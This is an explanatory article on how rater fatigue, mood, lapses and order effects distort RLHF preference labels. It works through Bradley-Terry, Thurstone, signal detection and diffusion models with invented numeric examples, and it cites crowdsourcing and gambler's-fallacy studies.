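# Human Raters as Measuring Instruments in AI Training: Fatigue, Mood, Order Effects and Calibration

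## What does it mean to treat a human rater as a measuring instrument?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of which output is better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write a rule to check, such as the clarity of an explanation or the kindness of a reply. They show people two outputs for the same request and ask which one they prefer. The people who answer, whether paid workers or users of a product, are called raters, and the record of each choice is called a preference label.

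A label depends on the two outputs being compared, but it may also depend on the rater's state, meaning a temporary condition such as tiredness, mood, distress or the after-effect of the last few items. Treating the rater as a measuring instrument means asking what an engineer would ask about a scale: how much repeated readings vary, whether they are consistently too high or too low, and whether they change over the day.

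### Training on preferences

The standard method comes from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, a language model built to continue text, and trained it to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Training it on preferences then took three steps.

1. Collect preference labels. About 40 contractors, most of whom had passed a screening test, ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons.
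2. Fit a reward model. This is a second neural network, which takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Training adjusts it until the outputs that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
3. Optimise the AI against the reward model. The AI writes replies to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely.

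Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

The third step needs a safeguard, because the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters. An AI under enough pressure to score well can drift towards outputs that score well and that no rater would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the AI moves away from its starting point:

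training score = reward − β × log(probability of the output now / probability at the start)

If β is 0.1 and training has made a reply ten times as likely as it was, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.3, or 0.23 points. The change is worthwhile only if the reply's reward is higher by roughly that much. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a larger β holds the AI closer to its starting point, while a smaller one lets it move further to increase reward. The penalty limits how far the AI moves but doesn't correct the direction, which comes from the labels.

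### The Bradley-Terry formula

Raters supply choices, and step three needs scores. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If output A has score rA and output B has score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If rA = 3 and rB = 2, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. The probability is 50% with no gap and 95% with a gap of 3. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap.

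Fitting a reward model uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. If 73 of 100 labels favour A, the best-fitting gap between the scores of A and B is about 1, and if 82 do, it is about 1.5. The fitted gap grows by about 0.5 regardless of what caused the nine extra labels for A.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind treating human raters as measuring instruments. The first is that preferences are transitive, so a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The second is that a single number captures everything that matters about an output. The third is that the probability of choosing one output over another depends only on the difference between the two outputs' numbers. The fourth is that labels are independent across pairs and do not depend on who the rater is.

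Real raters break all of these at times. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, to people judging each pair on a different quality. For example, accuracy might decide the first comparison, warmth the second and brevity the third. The paper also cites a proof that pairwise labels alone are not enough to identify hidden types of rater within a mixed group. Identifying them requires raters to rank three or more outputs at a time.

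The formula does allow for inconsistency. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents it as a random utility model. Roughly, the rater values each output at its score plus a random disturbance, which varies from one occasion to the next, and picks the output with the higher total. (Bradley-Terry draws the disturbance from a Gumbel distribution, Thurstone's older model from a normal one.) Real ratings clearly contain some such disturbance. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If every pair had the same gap in score and raters erred independently, each rater would be picking the better output about 84% of the time.

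But the disturbance in the model is new for every label and has no preferred direction. The right-hand side of the formula has no term for the rater, the hour or the previous item. If tiredness pushes many raters the same way, that shift ends up in rA and rB because no other term can account for it.

### Imprecise, offset or drifting

A bathroom scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy is biased, and one that gives a different reading each time is noisy. The blogger Jason Collins takes the comparison from a 2016 article by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and co-authors. A scale can also drift, reading correctly at the start of the day but less accurately as its spring warms.

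Each kind of error in a scale has a different fix. If the scale is imprecise, the user can take more readings and average them. If it is offset, more readings don't help, and the user has to weigh an object of known weight to find the error and subtract it. If it drifts, the user has to repeat that check regularly, because a correction made in the morning will be wrong by the afternoon. In rating work, the equivalent of the known weight is an anchor item, an output with an agreed reference score that the organiser slips in among the rest.

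Comparing outputs in pairs removes one kind of offset. A severe rater who marks everything two points lower than colleagues still picks the same winner, because both outputs lose two points. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, strategy professor Olivier Sibony makes the general point that people agree more when they compare two things than when they place one on a scale. Severity does affect star ratings, thumbs up or down, and verdicts such as "harmful". Attribute reweighting, where a rater gives one quality, such as warmth, more weight than before at the expense of another, can still distort comparisons.

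*Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, provides terms that help to separate differences between people from changes within one person. A review in the Michigan Law Review, *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, explains them using criminal judges. Level noise is a difference in overall harshness, as when one judge generally gives longer sentences than another. Stable pattern noise is a lasting difference in how a judge reacts to particular cases, such as special harshness towards one type of crime. Occasion noise, which includes variation caused by a rater's state, comes from conditions at the moment of decision, such as the judge's mood or the weather.

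Occasion noise is the inconsistency in one person's judgments of the same thing at different times. Collins reports that when pathologists unknowingly judged the same biopsy twice, their two severity ratings correlated at 0.63, where perfect consistency would give 1. Character Lab's *Noise* page reprints an exercise from the book in which readers use a stopwatch to try to produce five laps of exactly ten seconds without looking. The variation between one person's laps is noise, and if the laps all run short, that is bias. According to the book, occasion noise is a smaller part of pattern noise than lasting differences between people, so a rater's mood or fatigue on a given day may well matter less than which rater got the item.

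### Ten invented labels

Size is not the only thing that matters, though. It also matters whether the errors point the same way.

Suppose ten raters compare output A, which is accurate but blunt, with output B, which is warmer and contains a factual slip. Under good conditions the typical rater favours A by 1.5 points on some private scale. Each rater also has a random error, and the errors here add up to exactly zero. Now let the same raters judge the pair late in a long shift, and suppose that checking facts has become a chore, so that all ten move two points towards B. (Whether tiredness really does this is an empirical question. The numbers are made up.)

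| Rater | Random error | Margin for A, rested | Choice | Margin for A, late in shift | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1.5 | B | −3.5 | B |
| 2 | −2 | −0.5 | B | −2.5 | B |
| 3 | −1 | +0.5 | A | −1.5 | B |
| 4 | −1 | +0.5 | A | −1.5 | B |
| 5 | 0 | +1.5 | A | −0.5 | B |
| 6 | 0 | +1.5 | A | −0.5 | B |
| 7 | +1 | +2.5 | A | +0.5 | A |
| 8 | +1 | +2.5 | A | +0.5 | A |
| 9 | +2 | +3.5 | A | +1.5 | A |
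| 10 | +3 | +4.5 | A | +2.5 | A |
| Average or count | 0 | +1.5 | 8 to 2 for A | −0.5 | 6 to 4 for B |

Two of the rested raters wrongly prefer B, but the majority prefers A. Late in the shift, the majority wrongly prefers B. A reward model fitted to this pair alone would score A 1.4 points above B from the rested raters' judgments and 0.4 points below B from the late-shift judgments.

Adding more raters in the same condition reduces random error but does not remove a bias they all share. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman tells Evan Nesterak that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. The late shift has a bias of 2 and random errors with a variance of 3, so one late label has an expected squared error of 4 + 3 = 7. Averaging n independent labels divides only the variance by n, so the expected squared error falls to 4.3 with ten labels and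 4.003 with a thousand.

Agreement among raters does not rule out a shared distortion either. Kahneman notes that an organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer, by giving many people the same case and looking at the spread. But the spread of the margins in the table is identical in both conditions. Ouyang and colleagues ran a stronger check. They split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the unseen group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. The models had therefore learned something common to the raters, but the test cannot show whether it was good judgment or a distortion that all the groups shared.

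This also makes "occasion noise" a slightly misleading name for the effects of rater state. If raters have good and bad hours at different times, the effects scatter and averaging reduces them. If everyone works the same shift or through the same distressing material, the effects can push ratings in the same direction, and averaging won't remove them. Kahneman's example in McKinsey Quarterly is that judges hand down harsher sentences on hot days. Whether or not that finding holds up, it illustrates a shared influence, because all the judges in a town have the same hot days.

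### If there is no true value

The comparison with a scale is imperfect. A person has a weight before stepping on the scale, but it is much less clear that a rater has a preference between two chatbot replies before being asked for one.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue for this objection in *Position*, drawing on sixty years of behavioural research. People answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, then give a different answer months later. They choose A over B when asked to pick, but give B the higher rating. They react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate. The psychologist Paul Slovic concluded in 1995 that people often construct a preference while being questioned, using whatever considerations come to mind. On this view, a tired rater and a rested one may be constructing two different preferences rather than misreporting a single underlying one.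 Lambert's *Lecture 8* draws on economic theory instead. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single number can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey certain axioms, and Lambert argues that essentially none of these axioms hold in RLHF.

The objection is strong for some labels and weak for others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many rating tasks, especially those with a clear difference in quality, plausibly meet the conditions for measurement, and that somebody who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on. They worry about value-laden questions, such as political neutrality or emotional support, and about answers that change with the wording or the order of presentation. They measured inconsistency in two AI datasets and found that in one of them the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction.

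A related difficulty is that someone has to decide which variability counts as noise. Kahneman defines noise as unwanted variability, and grants that nobody wants all film reviewers to agree. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* asks why, when a lenient judge differs from an average one, the lenient judge is considered the noisy one.

So "miscalibrated" cannot mean "far from the true preference". It can still mean two useful things.

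A rater can err by departing from an agreed standard. Developers give raters written instructions, and a label that breaks them is wrong even if it matches the rater's own preference. Developers can also change the standard. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so a label that was right in one phase could be wrong in the other. Standards can also be unclear. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues report an earlier project in which paid raters agreed with the researchers on only 46% of items in a summarisation task. On a small subset of the labelling tasks, the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so no rater could have consistently matched them all.

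The other meaning is departure from the judgment the same rater would make under better conditions, when rested, unhurried, and not fresh from an unusually bad item. This definition needs no outside authority on taste. An organiser can test for such departures with hidden repeats, showing the same pair to the same rater at different times without notice. Conflicting answers show that something changed, but deciding which answer to keep requires an argument about which conditions are better. That argument is easy for tiredness, since hardly anyone would choose to have exhausted people check facts. It is harder for distress, because a rater who has just read several messages from grieving users may judge a brisk reply to the next one too harshly, or may notice a coldness that other raters missed.

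The two meanings can give different verdicts on the same rater. Someone who marks down blunt answers every day departs from the standard but is consistent with their own usual ratings. That is stable pattern noise, and rest will not remove it. The second meaning, consistency with oneself, is the relevant one for the effects of rater state.

### Human labels in 2026

AI developers mostly buy preference labels from specialist vendors. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a smaller contract as worth about $500,000 over six weeks, with labels delivered weekly. Buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one output on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually train only on which output they preferred. Developers also collect labels from chatbot users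 by showing them two replies side by side or putting a thumbs-up button under a reply.

RLHF is now one stage of training among several. For mathematics and code, developers rely on rewards that a program can verify, and AI systems write many of the preference labels that people used to write. Lambert says that people outside the companies don't know the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models. Human judgment is still used where answers can't simply be marked right or wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues give safety training, personalisation and evaluation as examples.

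Little public data is available for checking human raters as measuring instruments. Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items and timing information that would show whether a rater's judgment had changed.

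## What can go wrong inside a single comparison?

Psychologists studied comparisons long before anyone trained a reward model on them. Psychophysics, the study of how people judge stimuli, began with questions such as which of two cylinders feels heavier or which of two greys looks darker. A person who compares the same pair twice sometimes gives different answers.

The field's models describe the steps between seeing two items and choosing one, and a rater's state could disturb any of them. A tired rater might form a vaguer impression of each output, require more evidence before calling something harmful, stop reading and click on the left one, or care less about accuracy. These four faults can produce similar labels but affect a reward model differently. All numbers in the examples below are invented for illustration.

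### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone extended psychophysics to qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. He proposed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that an item evokes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and that these impressions form a bell curve around the most common one. When a person compares two items, each evokes one impression, and the person picks the item that evokes the stronger impression.

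Suppose outputs A and B evoke average impressions μA and μB, with spreads (standard deviations) σA and σB. Let r be the correlation between the two impressions' deviations from their averages within the same comparison. Then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Thurstone set out five cases of the law, each with more simplifying assumptions than the last. The simplest assumes that r is zero and that both items have the same spread, σ:

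P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / (√2σ))

If σ is 1, A wins 76% of the time when the true gap is 1 and 92% of the time when the gap is 2.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives almost the same probabilities as Thurstone's. If you multiply Thurstone's gaps by 1.2 and put them into Bradley-Terry, the two probabilities never differ by more than about one percentage point. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) notes that the two models usually fit data very similarly. Thurstone's is more useful here because, unlike Bradley-Terry, it has a separate term for the rater's noise.

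### Sensitivity and criterion

A rater who labels a single output "harmful" or "harmless" needs a threshold, unlike a rater who compares two outputs. Signal detection theory describes how that threshold works. The theory covers any yes-or-no judgment from imperfect evidence, and *Signal Detection Theory*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the examples of a medical test and a criminal trial. The theory separates sensitivity, how well a person tells the two kinds of case apart, from the criterion, the point at which the person switches from one answer to the other.

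Say that harmless outputs average 0 on a rater's private scale of apparent harm, harmful ones average 2, and both have a spread of 1. With a criterion of 1, the rater flags 84% of the harmful outputs (hits) and 16% of the harmless ones (false alarms). The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z is the reverse of Φ and turns a percentage back into standard deviations. Here d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2.

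Now suppose the hit rate falls to 69%. The rater may have moved the criterion up to 1.5, in which case false alarms also fall, to 7%, and d′ is still 2. Or the rater's impressions may have become twice as noisy, in which case false alarms rise to 31% and d′ drops to 1. A manager who tracks only how many harmful outputs the rater catches can't tell which happened. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make this complaint about research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for occasional signals. They add that many common vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to calculate sensitivity reliably.

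Some experiments have separated the two. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last blocks of a visual task done by 99 young adults. By the end, participants were less willing to report a signal, less able to see one, and more prone to lapses of attention. The loss of sensitivity is the least certain of these findings. In an online replication, Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, found decisive evidence for lapses and strong evidence for a shift in criterion, but only anecdotal evidence for lower sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, a commentary that reanalysed data from 553 people on another task, also points to the criterion and lapses as the general mechanisms. None of these tasks involved comparing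 AI outputs, but the results show that one long session can cause several faults at once.

### Speed and accuracy

Thurstone's law leaves out how long a rater spends on a pair, which the rater's state may well affect. Evidence-accumulation models include this time. The best known is the drift diffusion model, which *The Drift Diffusion Model* (Krajbich, 2026) likens to a tug-of-war. The person takes in noisy evidence for one option or the other, keeps a running total of the difference, and chooses when the total reaches a boundary. The drift rate is the average strength of the evidence, and the boundary is how much evidence the person requires.

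Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version with two formulas:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The drift v is the difference in value between the two outputs, a is the boundary, and tanh is a function that levels off at 1. The first formula is Bradley-Terry with v multiplied by 2a. A hasty rater has a smaller a, and so appears to have weaker preferences than a careful one even if both value the outputs identically.

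| Rater | Drift | Boundary | Chooses A | Average decision time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.58 | 1 | 76% | 0.90 |
| Hurried | 0.58 | 0.5 | 64% | 0.24 |
| Careful, but with weaker evidence | 0.29 | 1 | 64% | 0.97 |

The last two raters make identical choices. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that choices depend only on the product of the boundary and the drift, so no number of choices can separate the two. Response times can separate them because the hurried rater takes about a quarter as long as the careful one, while the rater with weaker evidence takes slightly longer than the careful one.

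The model has good experimental support for simple tasks. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, asked people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. They could explain the effect of telling people to be fast or accurate by changing only the boundary, and the effect of harder displays by changing only the drift. But they restrict the model to decisions that take a single step and average less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds. Comparing two long chatbot replies involves reading, checking and sometimes changing one's mind, so the table illustrates the logic but can't be used to estimate real raters' boundaries.

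### Fault one: noisier impressions

If the rater's σ doubles from 1 to 2 in the earlier pair with a true gap of 1, A wins 64% of the time instead of 76%. The log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1 − P), fall from 1.15 to 0.57. Bradley-Terry uses the log-odds as the gap between two scores, so a reward model fitted to this pair would learn a gap about half the right size. Hurry has the same effect, as the diffusion table shows.

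A is still ahead, and more labels make that easier to see. With the original noise, the majority of nine independent labels favours A about 96% of the time. With doubled noise, a majority vote needs about 35 labels to be equally reliable. More labels don't restore the size of the gap, because they only make the estimate of A's win rate more precise, and with doubled noise that rate stays at 64%.

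How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that for some uses a reward model needs only to rank outputs correctly. One such use is generating several replies and keeping the best. If the AI trains against the scores with a penalty for moving away from where it started, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty. The AI then learns less from the labels than it should, but in the right direction, and the developer can compensate by lowering the penalty.

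### Fault two: a moved criterion

A generous mood that adds one point to both outputs' scores cancels out in a comparison, as a severe rater's harshness does. The gap is still 1, so A still wins 76% of the time.

Thurstone wrote that someone in a slightly more generous mood than usual may see more excellence in both of the handwriting specimens being compared. In his law, such a mood makes r, the correlation between the two impressions, positive. If half the variance in each impression comes from a mood that affects both items equally, r is 0.5, the denominator falls from 1.41 to 1, and A wins 84% of the time. A rater whose scores vary a good deal from day to day can therefore be quite consistent when comparing pairs.

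Separate judgments, whether scores or labels, don't have this protection against leniency. When raters label outputs as harmful or harmless, a more lenient rater uses a higher criterion for calling an output harmful. In the earlier example, raising the criterion from 1 to 1.5 cut the share of harmful outputs caught from 84% to 69%.

A rater's mood cancels out in a paired comparison only if it adds the same amount to both outputs. If the rater already thinks so highly of A that there is little room to think better of it, a generous mood might add one point to B but only half a point to A. The gap then halves, and A's share falls to 64%.

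A tie option, as on the five-point scale that Lambert shows, brings the criterion back into comparisons. A rater might declare a tie whenever the two impressions differ by less than half a point. With a true gap of 1 and σ of 1, this rater picks A 64% of the time, B 14%, and neither 22%. If the rater grows more cautious and requires a full point of difference, the figures become 50%, 8% and 42%. A developer who discards the ties would then see A's share of the remaining labels rise from 82% to 86%, even though the rater's view of the outputs hasn't changed.

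### Fault three: lapses into a default

In a lapse, the rater answers without judging the pair, for instance by clicking the left-hand output. Suppose a rater lapses on 20% of pairs and otherwise picks A 76% of the time.

- If A is on the left half the time, A wins 0.8 × 76% + 0.2 × 50% = 71% of the labels.
- If A is always on the left, it wins 81%.
- If A is always on the right, it wins 61%.

If the rater lapses on 40% of pairs and A is always on the right, A wins only 46% of all pairs. Most labels would then favour B, even though the rater prefers A when they look. Randomising the positions prevents this, and the lapses then only shrink A's lead.

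Randomising positions does not correct a default that depends on the output itself. A rater who stops reading might pick the longer reply, whichever side of the screen it is on. If B is longer, A's share is 61% however the developer arranges the pair. The reward model may then learn to reward length, because the lapses all favour longer replies.

Lapses differ from noise most clearly on easy pairs. With a true gap of 6, a rater whose noise has doubled is still right 98% of the time, but a rater who lapses on 20% of pairs can't do better than 90%, however obvious the answer. *Psychophysical measurements in children* calculates in the same way that a 5% lapse rate caps accuracy at 97.5%. It also describes estimating the rate by mixing in some very easy items, known as catch trials, and counting the mistakes. The equivalent in rating work would be a pair in which one output is plainly nonsense.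 The estimate can be too high, because a mistake on an easy item sometimes comes from poor sensitivity. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* therefore counts errors as lapses only if they would remain however easy the items became.

A rater can also lean towards one side without ignoring the outputs. In the diffusion model, the running total then starts closer to one boundary. If two outputs are equally good, the boundary is 1, and the left-hand output has a head start of 0.2, the rater picks it 60% of the time. If the rater hurries and the boundary falls to 0.5, that rises to 70%, because the rater gathers less evidence to offset the same head start. Krajbich says researchers often use the starting point to represent a tendency to repeat earlier responses.

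### Fault four: attribute reweighting

Suppose response A scores 2 for accuracy and 0 for warmth, and response B scores 1 for accuracy and 2 for warmth. The rater's overall impression is a weighted sum of the two scores.

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Output B | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

A rater who puts 0.7 of the weight on accuracy slightly prefers A, while one who weights the qualities equally prefers B by half a point. With σ at 1, that change in weights lowers A's share of the labels from 53% to 36%. A smaller change would be enough to flip the preference, since a rater prefers B whenever accuracy gets less than two thirds of the weight.

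This rater can still perceive both qualities and has no lapses. Under the old weights, the labels for this pair were split almost evenly, while under the new ones 64% of them favor B. If the pair were repeated without the rater's knowledge while the rater was in the same state, it would usually get the same answer. A developer who judges label quality by agreement could therefore conclude that the raters had improved.

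A change in how much a rater cares about each quality can reverse their preference only when the qualities conflict. If response A is more accurate than response B and equally warm, a rater who cares less about accuracy sees a smaller gap but still prefers A. The damage is therefore concentrated in pairs where the AI has to learn a trade-off, such as whether to correct a user who is upset.

The diffusion model can also represent this fault. Krajbich notes that the drift can combine several attributes, with weights that change as attention shifts. A rater's state could plausibly change these weights, but only experiments can show whether tiredness or distress does so.

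### Averaging over good and bad hours

A dataset usually mixes labels from raters in different states. If half the labels on the pair above come from each set of weights, A wins about 45% of them, and the reward model scores B higher. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) models this by giving each state its own Bradley-Terry probability and averaging over the states in the data. In this analysis, the effects of state average out if they are independent and centre on a stable preference. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and does not claim to have found such a shift in real RLHF data.

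"Centre on a stable preference" is a stricter condition than it sounds, because a label records which output won but not by how much. A rater might see A ahead by 3 points on 30% of occasions, when the factual error in B seems serious, and B ahead by 1 point on the other 70%. A is then ahead by 0.2 points on average but wins only 46% of the labels, because a strong preference counts for little more than a mild one.

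Echenique and colleagues analyse the same problem for raters who differ from one another. When tastes vary, Bradley-Terry fitted to pooled choices may not recover the average preference, even with unlimited data. The error can be small in practice, as it was when they tested their method on 98 people choosing between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. On a measure where 1 means that the estimated weights have exactly the right proportions, estimates from choices alone levelled off at about 0.993, and adding response times raised this to 0.998. Those choices involved only two attributes, an amount and a delay, so the result is weak evidence that the error would also be small for chatbot replies.

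### When noise changes the winner

Noisier impressions, hurry, and lapses when the outputs' positions are randomised shrink the learned gap between two outputs but leave the better one ahead. The learned preference is pushed in the wrong direction when raters change how much weight they give to different qualities, shift their threshold for labelling single outputs, or fall back on a default that favours some feature of the output. Noise leaves the better output ahead only if it is about equally strong across everything the reward model has to compare.

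Labels with a threshold are one exception. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, the rater from earlier, with a criterion of 1, flags 193 outputs. If the rater's impressions become twice as noisy and the criterion doesn't change, the number rises to 328, and nearly all of the extra ones are harmless. The noise raises impressions as often as it lowers them, but far more outputs lie below the criterion than above it, so far more cross it upward by accident than downward. An AI trained on those labels would learn to refuse too much.

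Comparisons have a similar weakness when noise differs between items. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, where judges' impressions vary more for some than for others. The true gap in one pair is 1.5 times the gap in another, yet judges would pick the better specimen 71% of the time in either pair. Anyone who inferred the gaps from these choices would wrongly conclude that they were equal.

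The same thing can happen if hard prompts always come late in a shift. Suppose raters spend the morning on casual conversations, where the outputs differ by one point of warmth, and the late afternoon on technical questions, where they differ by one point of accuracy. The raters value the two points equally. If σ is 1 in the morning and 2 by late afternoon, the warmer output wins 76% of its comparisons and the more accurate one wins 64%. A reward model fitted as if the noise were constant will give a point of accuracy half the weight of a point of warmth.

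The reward model ranks a new pair wrongly even though every pair in this dataset has the right winner. If response A is 1.5 points more accurate than response B, and B is 1 point warmer, the raters would prefer A by half a point. The model adds only 0.75 points for A's accuracy but 1 point for B's warmth, so it scores B a quarter of a point higher. If the developer had shuffled the prompts across the day, the late-afternoon noise would have shrunk both gaps equally, and the model would have scored A higher.

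## Do the items a rater has just seen change the next judgment?

Raters work through a queue, so they make nearly every judgment right after another. A sequence effect is any influence of earlier items on the current judgment. Sequence effects are the easiest part of a rater's state to study because researchers need only a record of who saw what in which order, not reports of how tired or upset the raters were.

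Contrast is one of the three sequence effects that come up most often. A rater who has just read an excellent answer finds the next one disappointing. Lower scores then tend to follow high ones, so successive judgments are negatively correlated. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) reports a similar experience from one annotator. After several opinionated texts in a row, the annotator felt they had begun looking for signs of objectivity and had rated the following texts as more objective than they otherwise would have.

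In assimilation, the rater uses the last score as a starting point and doesn't move far enough from it. After an 80, the next score is closer to 80 than it would otherwise have been, which makes the correlation between consecutive scores positive.

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a streak is due to end. A rater who has called four outputs harmless may expect the fifth to be harmful before reading it. This also makes the correlation between consecutive judgments negative.

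Neighbouring labels can also be correlated because the items themselves are alike, for instance if a vendor sorts the queue by topic. Researchers therefore have to hold item quality constant.

### Crowd workers

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, did this with a regression on several existing datasets:

judgment now = β0 + β1 × previous judgment + β2 × expert judgment + random error

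The expert judgment accounts for the item's quality, so β1 is zero if workers judge each item on its own merits. A positive β1 suggests assimilation, and a negative one suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy.

Two of the datasets had only two possible labels. In one, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another. In the other, they judged which of two events happened first. Among workers who were right at least 60% of the time, β1 was −0.17 for the sentences and −0.57 for the events. If a worker had an even chance of giving an answer after the opposite one, the chance of giving it after the same answer would be about 46% in the sentence task and 36% in the event task. The negative correlations depend on leaving out careless workers, such as those who gave every item the same label. With everyone included, neither coefficient was statistically significant, and the one for events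 was positive.

When workers scored machine translations on a 100-point slider, β1 was instead positive, at 0.03 for good workers and 0.19 for workers whose scores had failed quality checks. Perhaps a slider with few instructions leads people to use their last score as a reference point, while a task with two answers leads them to guess how often each should come up. Mathur and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They found no significant effect when workers rated the emotions in news headlines, a task in which six other ratings came between one rating of an emotion, such as anger, and the next.

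A coefficient of 0.03 sounds negligible, but the effect on individual translations may be larger. Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. When the researchers averaged the scores of 15 workers, the gap was still 0.12, because every worker who did a given batch had seen it in the same order. This is a shared shift of the kind that extra raters don't remove. (Giving each rater a separate random order would turn it into random error.)

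The coefficient probably understates the effect. The translations had no expert scores, so the regression used the workers' average score as its measure of quality, and that average already included any shift the workers shared. The gap may overstate the effect because it isn't corrected for quality, so part of it could be due to chance in the order of the translations.

Mathur and colleagues did not expect the effect to change the ranking of whole translation systems, because each system's outputs appeared at random places in the queue. They were more worried about uses that rely on individual scores, such as training an automatic metric. Training a reward model also relies on individual labels.

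The effect also weakened as people worked. For good workers, β1 was 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch, 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. If tiredness made people rely on their previous score, the effect should have grown. The researchers suggest that workers were still settling into the scale early on. Workers who had failed the quality checks showed no such improvement.

A more recent paper, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), may show the opposite effect. Three annotators labelled tweets over several batches, and all three gave longer runs of identical labels as the work went on. They also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet in the training batch to under 9 by the sixth batch. The longer runs could come from assimilation, but they could also come from a shift in the annotators' criteria or a change in the tweets, because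 runs get longer whenever one label becomes more common. If an annotator's use of "negative" rises from 50% to 60%, the average run of negatives grows from 2 to 2.5 even if each label is independent of the last.

### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Crowd workers earn little for each item and may not care much about it. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) looked for sequence effects in experienced professionals and found negative correlations between consecutive decisions in three settings.

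- US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant after granting asylum to the previous one. The researchers estimate that the order of cases reversed about 2% of decisions.
- Loan officers in India reviewed real applications in an experiment that randomised the order. Among officers who approved about half of the applications and earned the same whatever they decided, the previous decision reversed up to 9% of the next ones. Paying for accuracy made the effect significantly weaker.
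- Baseball umpires were 1.5 points less likely to call a pitch a strike if they had called the previous one a strike, even when the two pitches being compared crossed the plate at the same point. The effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone.

The loan experiment gives the clearest evidence of the three because the researchers controlled the order of the applications and knew how the loans had turned out. The officers also had no quota to fill and knew their decisions wouldn't affect a real applicant, so they had no reason to alternate between being kind and strict.

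Contrast and the gambler's fallacy are harder to separate because they produce the same decisions. The gambler's fallacy acts before a person sees the next case, while contrast acts once there are two cases to compare. Chen and colleagues tested whether the quality of the previous case affected the next decision. If contrast is at work, an outstanding loan application should hurt the next one more than a barely acceptable one does, whereas under a simple gambler's fallacy only the decision to approve should matter. For judges and loan officers, the quality of the previous case had no detectable effect once the researchers accounted for the previous decision. This favours the gambler's fallacy, although they note that their measures of quality were imperfect and that they can't rule out contrast.

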